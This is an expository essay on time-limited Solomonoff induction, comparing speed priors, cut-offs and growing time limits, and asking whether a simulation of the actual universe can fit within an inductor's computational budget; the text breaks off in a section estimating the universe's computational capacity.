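# Time-limited Solomonoff induction when the actual universe is too expensive to be a hypothesis

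## Solomonoff induction and what a time limit changes

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis about where a stream of data comes from, and gives shorter programs more weight. It discards programs whose output conflicts with the data and predicts by a weighted vote of the rest. Its advocates regard it as the ideal of inductive reasoning. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), Rathmanner and Hutter argue that it solves the problem of induction, the question of how past observations can support conclusions about the future.

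No computer can run Solomonoff induction in full, and any version it could run has to limit how long the programs run. A program that simulates the physical universe might be short, if the laws of physics are few and simple, but still take far longer to run than the limit allows. The hypotheses would then not include the true explanation of the data. People who have thought about this case disagree about what such a predictor would learn instead.

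### Programs as hypotheses

Solomonoff induction starts with a universal machine, a fixed computer that can run any program. A program is a string of bits, which the machine reads from left to right, writing output as it goes and never erasing it. Some programs write a few bits and stop, while others write forever. Any data, such as a camera feed or a record of daily temperatures, can be written as a string of bits, and a program is a hypothesis about the data if its output begins with that string.

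Each program has the weight 2^(−length), with length in bits. The number comes from coin tossing. Someone who writes a program by tossing a fair coin for each bit will produce a particular 10-bit program with probability 2^(−10), about one in a thousand, and every further bit halves the chance. The probability that Solomonoff's mixture gives to a string x is the chance that the machine, running on coin tosses, writes x first:

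M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with x

The sum leaves out programs that only add unused bits to the end of one already counted. The probability that the next bit is a 1 is the total weight of the programs that fit the data and then output a 1, divided by the total weight of the programs that fit the data and then output another bit. This is the inductor Solomonoff proposed, where an inductor is any procedure that takes the data so far and returns probabilities for what comes next.

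A machine with only three programs is enough to show the arithmetic.

| Program | Length | Weight | Output | Steps per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 1/8 | 00000… | 1 |
| B | 5 bits | 1/32 | 01010… | 2 |
| C | 7 bits | 1/128 | 01011… | 1,000,000 |

Suppose the data so far are 0101. The second bit ruled out program A. Programs B and C both fit the data, with weights of 4/128 and 1/128. B outputs 0 next and C outputs 1, so the inductor gives probability 4/5 to 0 and 1/5 to 1. If the fifth bit is 1, it rules out B, and C holds all the remaining weight. These calculations don't use the running times in the last column.

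Infinitely many programs on a universal machine fit any finite string. Many of them print the data and then continue arbitrarily. Such a program has to contain the data, so if the data is long and complicated, the program is long and gets little weight. Rathmanner and Hutter explain that a mixture of all deterministic programs agrees, up to a constant factor, with a mixture of programs that assign probabilities to strings, so a hypothesis can also be a program that describes a chance process.

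### The guarantee and its assumption

Suppose that some program really does generate the data, and that the shortest such program has length K. Take as the error at each step the probability that the inductor failed to give to the bit that actually came. Then the errors, added up over the whole infinite future, obey

Σ_t (1 − M(x_t | x_<t)) ≤ K · ln 2

where x_t is the bit at step t, x_<t is everything before it, and ln 2 is about 0.69. If the true program is 1,000 bits long, the errors sum to less than 700 even if the data run on for trillions of bits, which means that they must shrink towards zero. For data with an element of chance, Solomonoff proved a similar result in 1978: the expected squared gaps between the inductor's probabilities and the true ones add up to no more than K · ln 2 plus a constant.

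The formula holds because the true program never drops out of the mixture, so it always contributes at least 2^(−K). The probability that the mixture assigns to the data therefore never falls below 2^(−K). This probability is the product of the probabilities that the inductor assigned to each observed bit in turn. An infinite product of numbers no greater than 1 can stay above a fixed positive number only if the numbers approach 1. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum and gives the bound.

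K measures how much there is to learn. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of an image that contains about a million bits of information and repeats forever. The bound allows on the order of a million errors, but the inductor makes nearly all of them during the first showing, because after that it only has to copy the image. K also depends on the choice of machine. One universal machine can imitate another using a fixed translation program, so changing the machine alters K by at most a constant. The philosopher Sterkenburg (2026) warns in *Solomonoff Induction* that for a given string this constant can be arbitrarily large.

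The guarantee rests on realizability, the assumption that the process generating the data is in the hypothesis class, meaning the set of programs to which the inductor gives weight above zero. When the assumption fails, the inductor suffers from misspecification. For the full mixture, realizability asks only that the process be computable. Rathmanner and Hutter call that a very weak demand, since in their view every physical system we know of is computable. Leon Lang's *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* starts from the same premise, that a computation produced our world, although Lang admits to being unsure that the universe is really discrete and computed. For Sterkenburg it remains a substantive assumption about nature, and one that is hard to evaluate. (A weaker guarantee compares the inductor with the best hypothesis in its class and needs no true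 one. Its worth is a separate dispute.)

### Why the full mixture cannot be computed

Computing M(x) exactly would require knowing which programs will ever write x. A program that has run for a million steps without output may write x at the next step or never, and no general procedure can tell which. We can run all programs in parallel and add each one's weight when it writes x. The total then rises towards M(x), but we can't tell how far below M(x) it still is. Predictions are harder to approximate because each is a ratio of two such totals, so the running estimate can move away from the true value as well as towards it.

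In a comment on Yudkowsky's *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (2021), a reader with the username gjm described an obvious approximation. Stage N runs every program of up to N bits for N steps, keeps those that match the data, and weights them in the usual way. For large N, this would find, for example, the shortest matching programs under a gigabyte that finish within 10^100 steps. gjm pointed out that it would give no bound on how far the results are from Solomonoff's predictions, because some shorter program that has not yet produced any output might still match the data.

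A cleverer algorithm would not avoid this difficulty. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam devised an argument against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic that applies to every computable inductor, and Sterkenburg gives it in a simple form. For any inductor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence by running the inductor at each step and writing down a bit whose predicted probability is no higher than the other's. A computer can produce this sequence, since it can run the inductor, but the inductor never learns to predict it. Every computable inductor therefore fails on some computable sequence. Sterkenburg concludes that any computable approximation to Solomonoff induction loses the one property that made the original distinctive, its success on all computable data.

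### The time cut-off

The simplest restriction uses two numbers, a length l and a time t. The inductor drops every program longer than l bits and every program that needs more than t steps for a prediction. The rule about steps is a time cut-off. The survivors keep their old weights:

M_tl(x) = the sum of 2^(−length(p)) · p(x) over all programs p with length ≤ l and time ≤ t

Here p(x) is the probability that program p gives to the string x. The formula is essentially the one in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter's exposition of AIXI, an idealised agent that chooses its actions using Solomonoff's mixture. There are roughly 2^l programs to try, so a prediction takes on the order of 2^l · t steps. That is finite but infeasible in practice, because a length limit of only 100 bits leaves about 10^30 programs.

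In the three-program example, a cut-off of 1,000 steps per bit removes C. After 0101 only B is left, and the inductor predicts a 0 with certainty. If C is the true source, the fifth bit is a 1, which the inductor gave probability zero, and it has no hypothesis left. The unlimited inductor would have made one large mistake and been right from the sixth bit onwards. A larger class would contain other programs that fit the data, such as one that outputs 01011 and then alternates, so the inductor could keep predicting. But the proof would no longer limit its errors, because the lower bound of 2^(−K) on the mixture's probability came from the true program's own contribution. Without that program, the lower bound is zero.

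For the guarantee to remain useful, Hutter assumes that the true process, or a sufficiently accurate approximation to it, lies within the two limits. He thinks this is often reasonable for problems such as classifying examples or finding the minimum of a function. He is more doubtful about strategic games, where the environment includes another player's thinking, and he mentions the chemistry of biomolecules as a physical environment that is hard to calculate. Allowing approximations is important because a fast program that is nearly right may be available even when a fast exact one is not.

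Raising the length and time limits admits more programs, but some short programs will always run too long to be included. Putnam's construction works against the cut-off inductor too, and the sequence that defeats it has a short program. That program needs only the two limits, a description of the inductor and an instruction to output whichever symbol the inductor gives the lower probability. Once l is large enough to hold the program, only its running time excludes it. It has to run the inductor at every step, so it takes longer than any program in the inductor's class. Two inductors with different limits also need not come to agree. Sterkenburg notes that two finite approximations may fail to converge on the same predictions even when the data come from a computable source.

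The best-known name in this area is AIXItl, a time-bounded relative of AIXI. Yudkowsky defines it in one line as AIXI with hypotheses limited in length and running time. That is the idea behind it, as described above, but Hutter's own construction differs in a way that matters for the later argument. He set the cut-off mixture aside because an agent built on it would only be guaranteed to match agents that plan by brute force within the same time per hypothesis, and such agents play chess poorly. AIXItl instead searches among programs that choose actions and estimate the reward they expect. It keeps only those for which it finds a proof, up to a set length, that the estimate never exceeds the program's expected reward under the full, unlimited mixture. It then runs all of these and follows the one with the highest estimate. Slow hypotheses about the environment, which a plain cut-off would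 exclude, therefore remain in the definition of success, and a fast program may reason about them without running them.

A gentler rule, the time penalty, keeps slow programs in the class at reduced weight, as the speed priors of the next section do.

### Simulating a world and predicting without one

Which programs a time limit removes depends on how they compute their output. Some compute a world and then locate the observer in it. Hutter's *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (2009) splits such a hypothesis into two programs. The first generates a universe, which he likens to a detailed three-dimensional film of everything from the big bang to the end. The second extracts one observer's observations from that film, so it has to specify where the observer is, which way it faces and what it can perceive. Among the pairs that reproduce the observations, Hutter selects the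 one with the smallest combined length.

The second program is needed because a very short program might generate every possible universe, but finding one observer among them would then take a long description. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) explains that theories positing a great many universes lack predictive power until they are joined to a description of how to extract the observer's experience. A program that computes a world from its laws and reads the observations off it is a world-simulating hypothesis, the formal counterpart of a scientific theory.

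Other programs predict observations without simulating what causes them. To predict the water level in a harbour, one program could simulate the sun, the moon, the earth and its oceans, and then read off the height of the water at a single quay. Another could add together a few dozen waves with suitable periods and heights, and contain nothing that corresponds to a moon. If both print the same figures, Solomonoff's formula distinguishes them only by length. Rathmanner and Hutter accept this, remarking that only the predictions matter for practical decisions, not the models behind them. *Law without law* (2017) goes further and takes the observer's states as basic. Its single postulate is that Solomonoff induction correctly predicts future observations, and it does not assume at the outset that there is a world or laws of physics.

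Without a time limit, hypotheses that simulate the world plausibly have an advantage on rich data. A few laws can account for tides, eclipses and falling stones together, whereas a program that only predicts may need separate entries for each. Running time favors the program that only predicts, because a simulator computes an entire universe to report the small part one observer sees, while a program that predicts tides with a sum of waves computes only that part.

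An inductor's beliefs are just the weights it gives to different programs. If the program that simulates the actual universe needs too much computation to be included, the weight must go to other programs. It might settle on a theory that needs less computation but still describes a world, or spread over many fast approximations that don't describe one. It might also settle on a program that has learnt to reason about a universe it could never simulate within the time limit.

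## How time-limited inductors rank hypotheses

A time-limited inductor needs a rule for trading off a program's length against its running time. The proposed rules differ so much that, on the same data, one gives nearly all the weight to a simulation of the world and another gives that simulation practically none.

### Four programs for a million bits

Suppose the data are a million bits from an instrument, and four programs account for them. The figures are invented, and the running times are totals for all million bits.

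| Program | Length (bits) | Prediction error (bits) | Running time (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 1,000,000 | 0 | 10^6 |
| Heuristic | 5,000 | 2,000 | 10^9 |
| World simulation | 1,000 | 0 | 10^40 |
| Brute-force search | 300 | 0 | 2^2000 (about 10^602) |

The lookup table contains the data and prints them. The heuristic combines rules of thumb and is nearly always right. The world simulation computes a universe from its laws and reads off the instrument's output. The brute-force search goes through an enormous list of candidates until one passes a test, then prints that candidate's output. The search program is short because it only has to describe the list and the test.

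A strict version of Solomonoff induction, in which every program must reproduce the data exactly, would discard the heuristic at its first mistake. *More and Less than Solomonoff Induction* argues that this is too strict for an inductor with limited resources. With a lot of data, it may be too hard to find even one program that runs within those limits and reproduces everything, which would leave the inductor with nothing to predict with. The essay proposes weighing programs by their fit to the data as well as their length. It adds that a program known to be wrong can still predict well, because a simple program may match the coarse features of a complicated one. For example, one cellular automaton (a grid of cells that change by fixed rules) can predict the density of black cells in another.

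The usual way to measure fit is to have the program give probabilities and to add to its score −log2 of the probability it gave the data. This is the number of extra bits needed to correct its predictions. A well-calibrated heuristic that gets about 140 of the million bits wrong needs about 2,000 bits of correction.

Each program then has a penalty in bits, and its weight is 2^(−penalty). If running time adds nothing to the penalty, the search has a penalty of 300 bits, the simulation 1,000, the heuristic 7,000 and the table 1,000,000. The search then has 2^700 times the weight of the simulation.

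A cut-off does not penalize running time up to the limit, and it excludes every program that exceeds it. With a limit of 10^15 steps, the simulation and the search are excluded and the heuristic ranks first. The same is true of any limit from 10^9 steps to just under 10^40, so a computer could become 10^30 times faster without changing which program ranks first. Below 10^9 steps, only the table is left.

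### Length plus the logarithm of time

Leonid Levin's rule is gentler. The Levin complexity of a string x is

Kt(x) = the smallest value of length(p) + log2 time(p, x) over all programs p that output x

where time(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to output x. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, turned this measure into a prior, which they write S_Kt, by giving each program the weight 2^(−length)/time. Doubling a program's running time halves its weight, exactly as one more bit of length does.

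The base-2 logarithm of 10^40 is about 133, so the simulation's total is 1,133 bits. It ranks first, ahead of the search at 2,300 bits and the heuristic at 7,030. The simulation takes 10^31 times as many steps as the heuristic, but under this rule that adds only 103 bits. The simulation would have to run for about 10^1,815 steps for the heuristic to rank above it.

The logarithm comes from the time it takes to search for a program. A blind search for a program of L bits has to try up to 2^L candidates. Running each for t steps takes 2^L · t steps, and the logarithm of that is L + log2 t. This also explains why the brute-force search does badly. A program can leave out n bits and find them by trying all 2^n possibilities, but the trials add at least n bits to the logarithm of its running time. In the example, the search is 700 bits shorter than the simulation, but the logarithm of its running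 time is nearly 1,900 bits larger.

In the three-program example of the previous section, a cut-off removed the slow program C, so the inductor had no hypothesis left if a 1 came after 0101. Under S_Kt, C stays in the mixture. The fast program B, which predicts a 0, has two million times C's weight, so the inductor is almost certain of a 0. If a 1 comes, B is ruled out and the inductor predicts using C.

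### Schmidhuber's speed prior

Schmidhuber objected to Solomonoff's mixture in *The Speed Prior* (2002) because it gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. His alternative, set out at length in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, starts from an algorithm called FAST, which runs all programs in phases. In phase i, FAST runs each program of length L ≤ i bits for 2^(i−L) steps. Program B is 5 bits long and needs 10 steps to print its first five bits. It gets 8 steps in phase 8 and 16 in phase 9, so it finishes in phase 9. Program C is 7 bits long, needs five million steps and finishes in phase 30. A program finishes in the first phase whose number is at least its length plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time. The number of the first phase that produces a string is therefore the string's Levin complexity, rounded up.

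FAST runs all programs at once, yet it produces each string as quickly as the fastest program for that string, up to a factor that depends on the program but not on how much of the string is printed.

Schmidhuber then postulates that all the data that the most efficient method can't compute within t steps should together have a prior probability inversely proportional to t. He means this as a claim about how probable different universes are; whether speed is a sign of truth is a separate question. Since each phase of FAST takes about twice as long as the one before, each should get half the probability:

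S(x) = the sum over all phases i of 2^(−i) × (the sum of 2^(−length(p)) over programs p that output x in phase i)

Schmidhuber also describes S as a coin-tossing game called GUESS. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads. If this takes i tosses, the player gets a budget of 2^i steps. The player then runs a program, tossing the coin to choose each bit the program reads and halving the budget each time. S(x) is essentially the probability that the output begins with x.

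Schmidhuber's prior, S, penalizes a program's length twice. The step budget is halved about L times for a program of L bits, so running it for t steps takes a starting budget of about 2^L · t, which has probability about 2^(−L)/t. The coin must also produce the program's bits, which has probability 2^(−L). Filan and colleagues confirm that S equals the sum of 2^(−2L)/t over programs, up to a constant factor. In the four-program example, with the heuristic's corrections written into its program, the penalty is 2,133 bits for the simulation, 2,600 for the search and 14,030 for the heuristic. Schmidhuber's prior favors short, slow programs more than Levin's rule does, so the search is only 467 bits behind the simulation, compared with 1,167 under Levin's rule.

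### A charge for every step

Michael Cohen suggested a much harsher rule in an online discussion of BoMAI, an idealised artificial agent that he had designed to work in a sealed room. Under this rule a program has the weight

2^(−length) · β^(time)

where β is a number slightly below 1. Each step multiplies the weight by the same factor, so the cost in bits grows in proportion to running time. If β is about 0.9999993, a million steps cost one bit. The heuristic's 10^9 steps then cost 1,000 bits, and the simulation's 10^40 steps cost 10^34.

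| Program | Time free | Length + log time | Schmidhuber's S | Cut-off at 10^15 steps | One bit per million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 1,000,000 | 1,000,020 | 2,000,020 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,001 |
| Heuristic | 7,000 | 7,030 | 14,030 | 7,000 | 8,000 |
| World simulation | 1,000 | 1,133 | 2,133 | excluded | about 10^34 |
| Brute-force search | 300 | 2,300 | 2,600 | excluded | about 10^596 |

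The entries are penalties in bits, and the hypothesis with the lowest penalty in a column has the most weight. A penalty per step works much like a time limit with a gradual cut-off. The simulation would outweigh the heuristic only if the penalty were less than about one bit per 10^36 steps.

The published design of BoMAI, in Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter's *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), has no time penalty. It gives each hypothesis the weight β^ℓ, where ℓ is the amount of memory the hypothesis may use during an episode, the period in which the agent works with a human operator behind a closed door. Between episodes a hypothesis has unlimited memory and time, so a slow simulation of the universe can still do its computation then. The weight is meant to make the agent favour hypotheses in which the outside world stands still while the door is shut, so that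 the agent sees nothing to gain from influencing that world. The paper assumes that the true environment is among the hypotheses and accepts that the agent would have to simulate the entire world.

The choice between a logarithmic and a proportional penalty for running time matters more as the data grow. Suppose that the heuristic keeps making errors at the same rate and the simulation keeps taking 10^34 steps per bit. After a billion bits, the heuristic's total penalty under Levin's logarithmic rule is about 2,005,000 bits, nearly all of it from errors. The simulation's total has risen by 10 bits, to 1,143. With a penalty of one bit per million steps, the heuristic's total grows by 0.003 bits for each new bit of data, and the simulation's grows by 10^28. The simulation therefore falls further behind as the data grow, although it has never made a mistake. A proportional penalty adds bits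 at a steady rate, as regular errors do, so it can keep a slow, accurate program behind a fast one that is always slightly wrong.

### When speed counts for too much

A program needs at least one step to print each bit, so no program can print a million bits in fewer than a million steps. The lookup table achieves that minimum. An inductor that ranked hypotheses by speed alone would therefore put a table first, whatever the data.

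However, these tables don't help predict the next bit. For every table that contains the data so far and continues with a 0, another of the same length and speed continues with a 1, so together they give each possibility a probability of one half. An inductor with an extreme preference for speed would therefore store its observations without learning to predict from them.

Tables rank below other programs only because they are longer, and a large enough penalty on running time cancels this disadvantage. In the example, the table overtakes the heuristic once the penalty exceeds one bit per 1,000 steps or so. A logarithmic penalty has the same effect if it is steep enough. The heuristic overtakes the simulation when each doubling of running time adds about 58 bits instead of one, and the table overtakes the heuristic at about 100,000 bits per doubling.

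The ranking also depends on the amount of data. Under Levin's ordinary rule, the table ranks above the simulation for roughly the first 1,100 bits, because that is too little data to justify a 1,000-bit theory with a long running time. After that, the simulation ranks higher, because the table grows by a bit with every observation while the simulation hardly grows.

### What speed priors can predict

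Fourteen years after Schmidhuber's 2002 paper, Filan and colleagues proved the first general bounds on a speed prior's prediction errors. They also showed that S_Kt has the two properties that had made S a speed prior. First, data that no program can produce within t steps have a total probability of at most 1/t. Second, if one program produces a sequence within a certain time, programs whose running time grows faster than that lose their share of the weight as the data accumulate. The second property depends on how running time grows, so it doesn't remove a program that is slower by a fixed factor, even a factor of 10^31.

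The bound for a deterministic source follows from the argument in the previous section, except that the true program now contributes 2^(−length)/time to the mixture. So the errors, as defined there, add up to no more than

(length + log2 time) · ln 2

For the world simulation, the bound on the errors is 785 after a million bits, compared with 693 for Solomonoff's own mixture. Under S, where length counts twice, it is 1,478. If the running time grows as a polynomial in the amount of data n, such as n^3, its logarithm grows only like log n, and so does the bound.

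For sources with an element of chance, the comparison is with a predictor that knows the true probabilities. Write L_n for the expected loss of that informed predictor over n steps, where the loss might be 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one. A predictor based on S_Kt has an expected loss of at most

L_n + 2D_n + 2√(L_n · D_n)

where D_n grows no faster than log n. Suppose that the informed predictor makes 100,000 errors in a million guesses because the source is noisy, and that D_n is 100. Then S_Kt makes at most about 6,500 more.

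The theorem covers every source whose probabilities a computer can estimate, to within a constant factor, in polynomial time. This includes a source that takes 10^34 steps per bit, since 10^34 · n is a polynomial and the large factor affects only the constants in the bound. Filan and colleagues contrast this with a method that Vladimir Vovk published in 1989. Vovk's predictor itself runs in polynomial time, but its user has to choose in advance a polynomial bound on the sources' running time, and the predictor has no guarantee for slower sources.

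Filan and colleagues left open whether Schmidhuber's original S predicts random sources equally well. The difficulty is again that program length counts twice. A program for random data has to include the random bits, so S may give the data only about the square of their true probability, whereas S_Kt comes within a polynomial factor of the true probability. If S gave exactly the square, it would turn odds of 9 to 1 into odds of 81 to 1. Filan and colleagues suspect that their result for random sources is false for S, but they proved only that their method can't show that the result holds for S.

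To approximate S for n bits of data, one can run FAST until the remaining phases can't add much. The phases after phase k add at most 2^(−k) in total, which leads to an algorithm whose running time is exponential in n. For S_Kt, the proven bound on the remainder is only 2/(k + 1), because many long programs might each contribute a little. The number of phases then has to grow exponentially with n, and since each phase takes twice as much work as the last, the running time is doubly exponential. If the data come from a polynomial-time program, the running time falls to polynomial for S and exponential for S_Kt.

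In the worst case, neither prior can be computed in polynomial time, even approximately. The proof uses Putnam's construction. If a polynomial-time algorithm could approximate the prior, then a polynomial-time algorithm could also generate a sequence that the prior predicts badly, and the error bound rules that out.

A speed prior favours fast programs but is not itself fast to compute. FAST would complete the world simulation in phase 1,133, after more than 10^341 steps, and would take far longer to reach the heuristic, because it would first have to try the shorter programs. The ranking determines which program should get the most weight once someone has found the candidates, but finding them by brute force takes more computation than running any of them except the search.

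### A time limit that grows

A fixed cut-off excludes slow programs forever. In *Making Solomonoff Induction Effective or You Can Learn What You Can Bound*, Zimmermann and Cremers let the limit grow as data arrive. After each observed bit, their inductor derives one more theorem from a set of mathematical axioms. Some of these theorems state that a particular function is total, meaning that a computer can calculate its value for every input and stop. After n bits, the inductor evaluates every function it has proved total so far at n and uses the largest value as its time limit. It runs every program of up to n bits until the program has produced n bits or reached the limit.

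The inductor permanently discards any program that outputs a wrong bit. If a program runs out of time, the inductor suspends it. The program may return once the time limit has grown, but each return halves its weight.

By the generator-predictor theorem, this inductor learns an infinite sequence if at least one program for the sequence has a running time that eventually stays below some function the axioms prove total. Learning the sequence means that the probability the inductor gives to the true continuation approaches 1, however far ahead it looks. In the proof, a program with such a bound is suspended only finitely many times, after which its weight stays fixed. Every other program makes a wrong prediction, remains suspended or has its weight halved again and again, so the total weight of those programs goes to zero.

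An inductor with stronger axioms can learn more sequences. RCA0, a weak system that logicians use to compare theorems, can prove totality for exactly the primitive recursive functions, which include polynomials, exponentials and towers of exponentials. It can't prove that the Ackermann function is total, because that function grows faster than every primitive recursive function. An inductor with only RCA0 therefore can't learn a sequence if every program for it needs time that grows like the Ackermann function. Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, proves that the Ackermann function is total, but it can't prove the same for some faster-growing functions.

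Such extreme sequences may have little to do with physical observation. Zimmermann and Cremers also consider a source that runs alongside the inductor and takes, on average, no more than some fixed number of steps per bit. The function n² eventually exceeds the running time of any such source, so even RCA0 is strong enough to learn them all. But the world simulation takes 10^34 steps per bit, so n² overtakes it only after 10^34 bits. A limit of 2^n would overtake it after 120 bits, when the program would still be too long to be considered, but the inductor would then have to run its programs for up to 2^n steps. A growing limit makes the true program learnable in principle, but the inductor still needs enough computation to run it. The theorem also covers only deterministic sequences, and Zimmermann and Cremers left random ones to later work.

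### Whether an efficient universal predictor could exist

The worst-case proofs rely on sequences designed to defeat one particular inductor. A more practical question is whether an efficient algorithm could learn to predict every efficient source, at least in typical cases. The answer depends on whether one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse for typical inputs. Nobody has proved they exist, but much of modern cryptography assumes they do.

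A program could contain a secret string of 1,000 random bits and use a cryptographic function to stretch it to a million bits. The program would be perhaps 2,000 bits long and run for 10^9 steps. In the example above, it would rank above the heuristic under all the rules in the table. But if the function is secure, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the output from coin tosses, so none can predict it noticeably better than chance. The inductor would have to find the secret, and trying every possibility would take up to 2^1000 attempts.

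Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin connected prediction with one-way functions in 1990. As Liu and Pass summarise the result in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020), universal extrapolation, the ability to continue the output of every polynomial-time machine, is infeasible if and only if one-way functions exist. Hirahara and Nanashima remark in slides that the 1990 paper gave high-level ideas without formal statements. Their paper *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (2023) built strong learning algorithms on the assumption that one-way functions do not exist. Pessiland is a hypothetical world in which many search problems are hard in typical cases but one-way functions do not exist, so cryptography fails too. According to *Learning with Simulators* (2026), Hirahara and Nanashima showed that in Pessiland an algorithm can learn any sequence that comes from a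 time-bounded process.

Liu and Pass found a similar equivalence for compression. Let K^t(x) be the length of the shortest program that outputs x within a time limit t, where t is a polynomial in the length of x. K^t ranks programs by length under a cut-off, whereas Levin's Kt adds the logarithm of the running time to the length. Their theorem, which *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) restates, is that K^t is "mildly hard" to compute for typical strings if and only if one-way functions exist. "Mildly hard" means that every efficient algorithm gets the answer wrong with at least some small probability, which shrinks no faster than polynomially as the strings get longer. So if cryptography is possible, no efficient algorithm can reliably compute even the length of the shortest program within the limit.

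Time limits also break a rule that connects compression with prediction. Without a limit, describing two strings together takes about as many bits as describing one and then using it to help describe the other. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) reports a proof by Longpré and Mocas that this rule fails for time-bounded descriptions if one-way functions exist. For example, anyone who has two large primes can quickly calculate their product, and the product determines the primes, but recovering them from it may take far too long.

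Researchers have recently looked for ways around the obstacle. Drawing a random string from a time-bounded universal mixture is easy. One tosses coins to write a program and runs it until the time limit. But a given string's probability is hard to calculate, because many different programs might produce it. *Learning with Simulators* describes being able to calculate these probabilities efficiently as roughly equivalent to one-way functions not existing, and its own method needs only approximate samples. Hirahara and Nanashima (2025) studied learning in Heuristica, another hypothetical world, where those search problems are easy in typical cases even if some instances remain hard. They proved that their algorithm avoids "computationally deep" strings, which are hard for every algorithm designed for typical cases. Roughly, these are strings whose short descriptions take a very long time to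 run.

Quantum computers would not obviously help. *Universal Inductive Inference of Quantum States* (2026) proves that if a quantum counterpart of one-way functions exists, no efficient quantum algorithm can solve the corresponding problem for quantum data from a polynomial number of observations, even in typical cases. The paper notes that for ordinary data, the existence of one-way functions already rules out an efficient universal learner, even one allowed polynomially many observations and a constant error rate.

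## Why the actual universe may fall outside the limit

The world simulation in the last section took 10^40 steps, a figure invented for the example. Nobody knows exactly how many steps a program for our own universe would take, but there are several reasons to expect it to exceed the time limit. The inductor is part of the universe it would have to simulate, the universe is very large, and quantum systems seem to take exponentially long to simulate on ordinary computers.

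### An inductor inside its own universe

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the problem with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He interacts with it only through the screen and controller, and he can hold the entire game in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to understand. She is smaller than it, so she can't store even one accurate, detailed model of it. A complete model would also have to include Emmy, and her model of herself would be as big as she is. AIXI resembles Alexei because it needs more computing power than any environment it considers.

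This argument is informal. An inductor could easily store part of the true hypothesis. If the laws of physics and the starting state take 1,000 bits to write down, any computer can store them. Running the program is harder. Suppose that the state of the universe takes N bits to record and the inductor has only m bits of memory. The inductor can then distinguish only 2^m of the 2^N possible states, so it can't follow every universe of that size step by step. It might still follow a universe whose states all compress well, such as a nearly empty one.

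*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh et al., 2025) proves a similar result in a formal model. One of its environments is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which a cell and its eight neighbours determine the cell's next colour. Life can carry out any computation, so an agent can exist in it as a pattern of cells. The agent occupies finitely many cells, which limits its memory and computing power, so some sequences of inputs and outputs are beyond it. The theorem doesn't show that the agent will ever meet one of those sequences.

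Suppose that an inductor with a time cut-off considers all programs of up to 100 bits and runs each for 10^15 steps. There are about 10^30 such programs, so a single prediction takes about 10^45 steps. A program that simulates the entire universe has to simulate the inductor as well. If each of the inductor's steps takes the program at least one step, that part alone takes at least 10^45 steps, which is 10^30 times the limit. Raising the limit doesn't help, because the inductor's own workload rises in proportion.

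The same problem arises when approximating a speed prior with FAST, which runs all programs in phases. Running FAST through phase k takes about 2^k steps. A 1,000-bit program that simulates the universe to the end of that run needs at least as many steps, so FAST wouldn't complete it until about phase k + 1,000. The prior S_Kt gives this program some weight by definition, but a computer running FAST inside the universe won't finish the program in time to use it.

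Both calculations assume that the program has to carry out the inductor's computation. The program could leave it out if the inductor had no effect on the data, for example if it only forecast tides and nobody acted on the forecasts. The program could also use a faster way to compute the inductor's answers, if one exists.

Removing the time limit doesn't solve the problem for every agent. AIXI considers only environments whose probabilities a computer can approximate from below, and AIXI itself is not computable even in that weak sense. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if an AIXI agent lives in a world that contains another one, the true environment is outside the first agent's hypothesis class, and theorems that assume realizability no longer apply.

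### Putnam's diagonal argument

An inductor's place in the world matters most when its predictions affect what happens next. The extreme case is Putnam's sequence, which always continues with a bit that the inductor assigned no higher probability than the alternative.

Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* used such sequences to work out how complicated a good predictor has to be. The program for the sequence is only a fixed number of bits longer than the predictor it defeats, so a predictor that can learn every sequence with a program of up to n bits must be about n bits long. Legg also showed that n bits plus a term that grows like log n are enough.

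Producing the sequence also takes barely longer than running the predictor, because reversing a bit takes almost no time. For the inductor in the example above, this is still about 10^45 steps per bit, against a limit of 10^15.

Ordinary equipment can produce such a sequence in the real world. If a lamp is wired to light whenever the inductor gives "light" a probability of one half or less, and the inductor's camera is pointed at the lamp, the camera records Putnam's sequence. People can have the same effect. Demski and Garrabrant mention rock-paper-scissors opponents who can predict each other, and a construction crew that looks at a map of the road it is building and then deliberately builds the road differently.

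The harm in such cases is limited, because an inductor that gives both outcomes a probability of one half does no worse than random guessing. Rock-paper-scissors players protect themselves in the same way by choosing each move a third of the time.

Putnam's argument also shows only that some sequence defeats each inductor, not that our world produces that sequence. Legg points out that a predictor that always predicts 0 will learn any sequence that ends in an unbroken run of 0s, however complicated its beginning. Similarly, a universe that takes very long to compute might produce data that are easy to predict. Most instruments don't respond to predictions about them, so for their data the argument that the universe may fall outside the limit has to rest on how much computation the universe itself would take.

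### The price of 10^120 operations

Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, estimated how many elementary operations the universe can have performed since the big bang. The estimate relies on a theorem by Margolus and Levitin. A system with energy E can change from one fully distinguishable state to another at most 2E/(πħ) times per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Lloyd took E to be the energy of all the matter from which light could have reached us, and multiplied the rate by the age of the universe. Leaving out small numerical factors, this gives

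operations ≈ ρ · c^5 · t^4 / ħ ≈ 10^120

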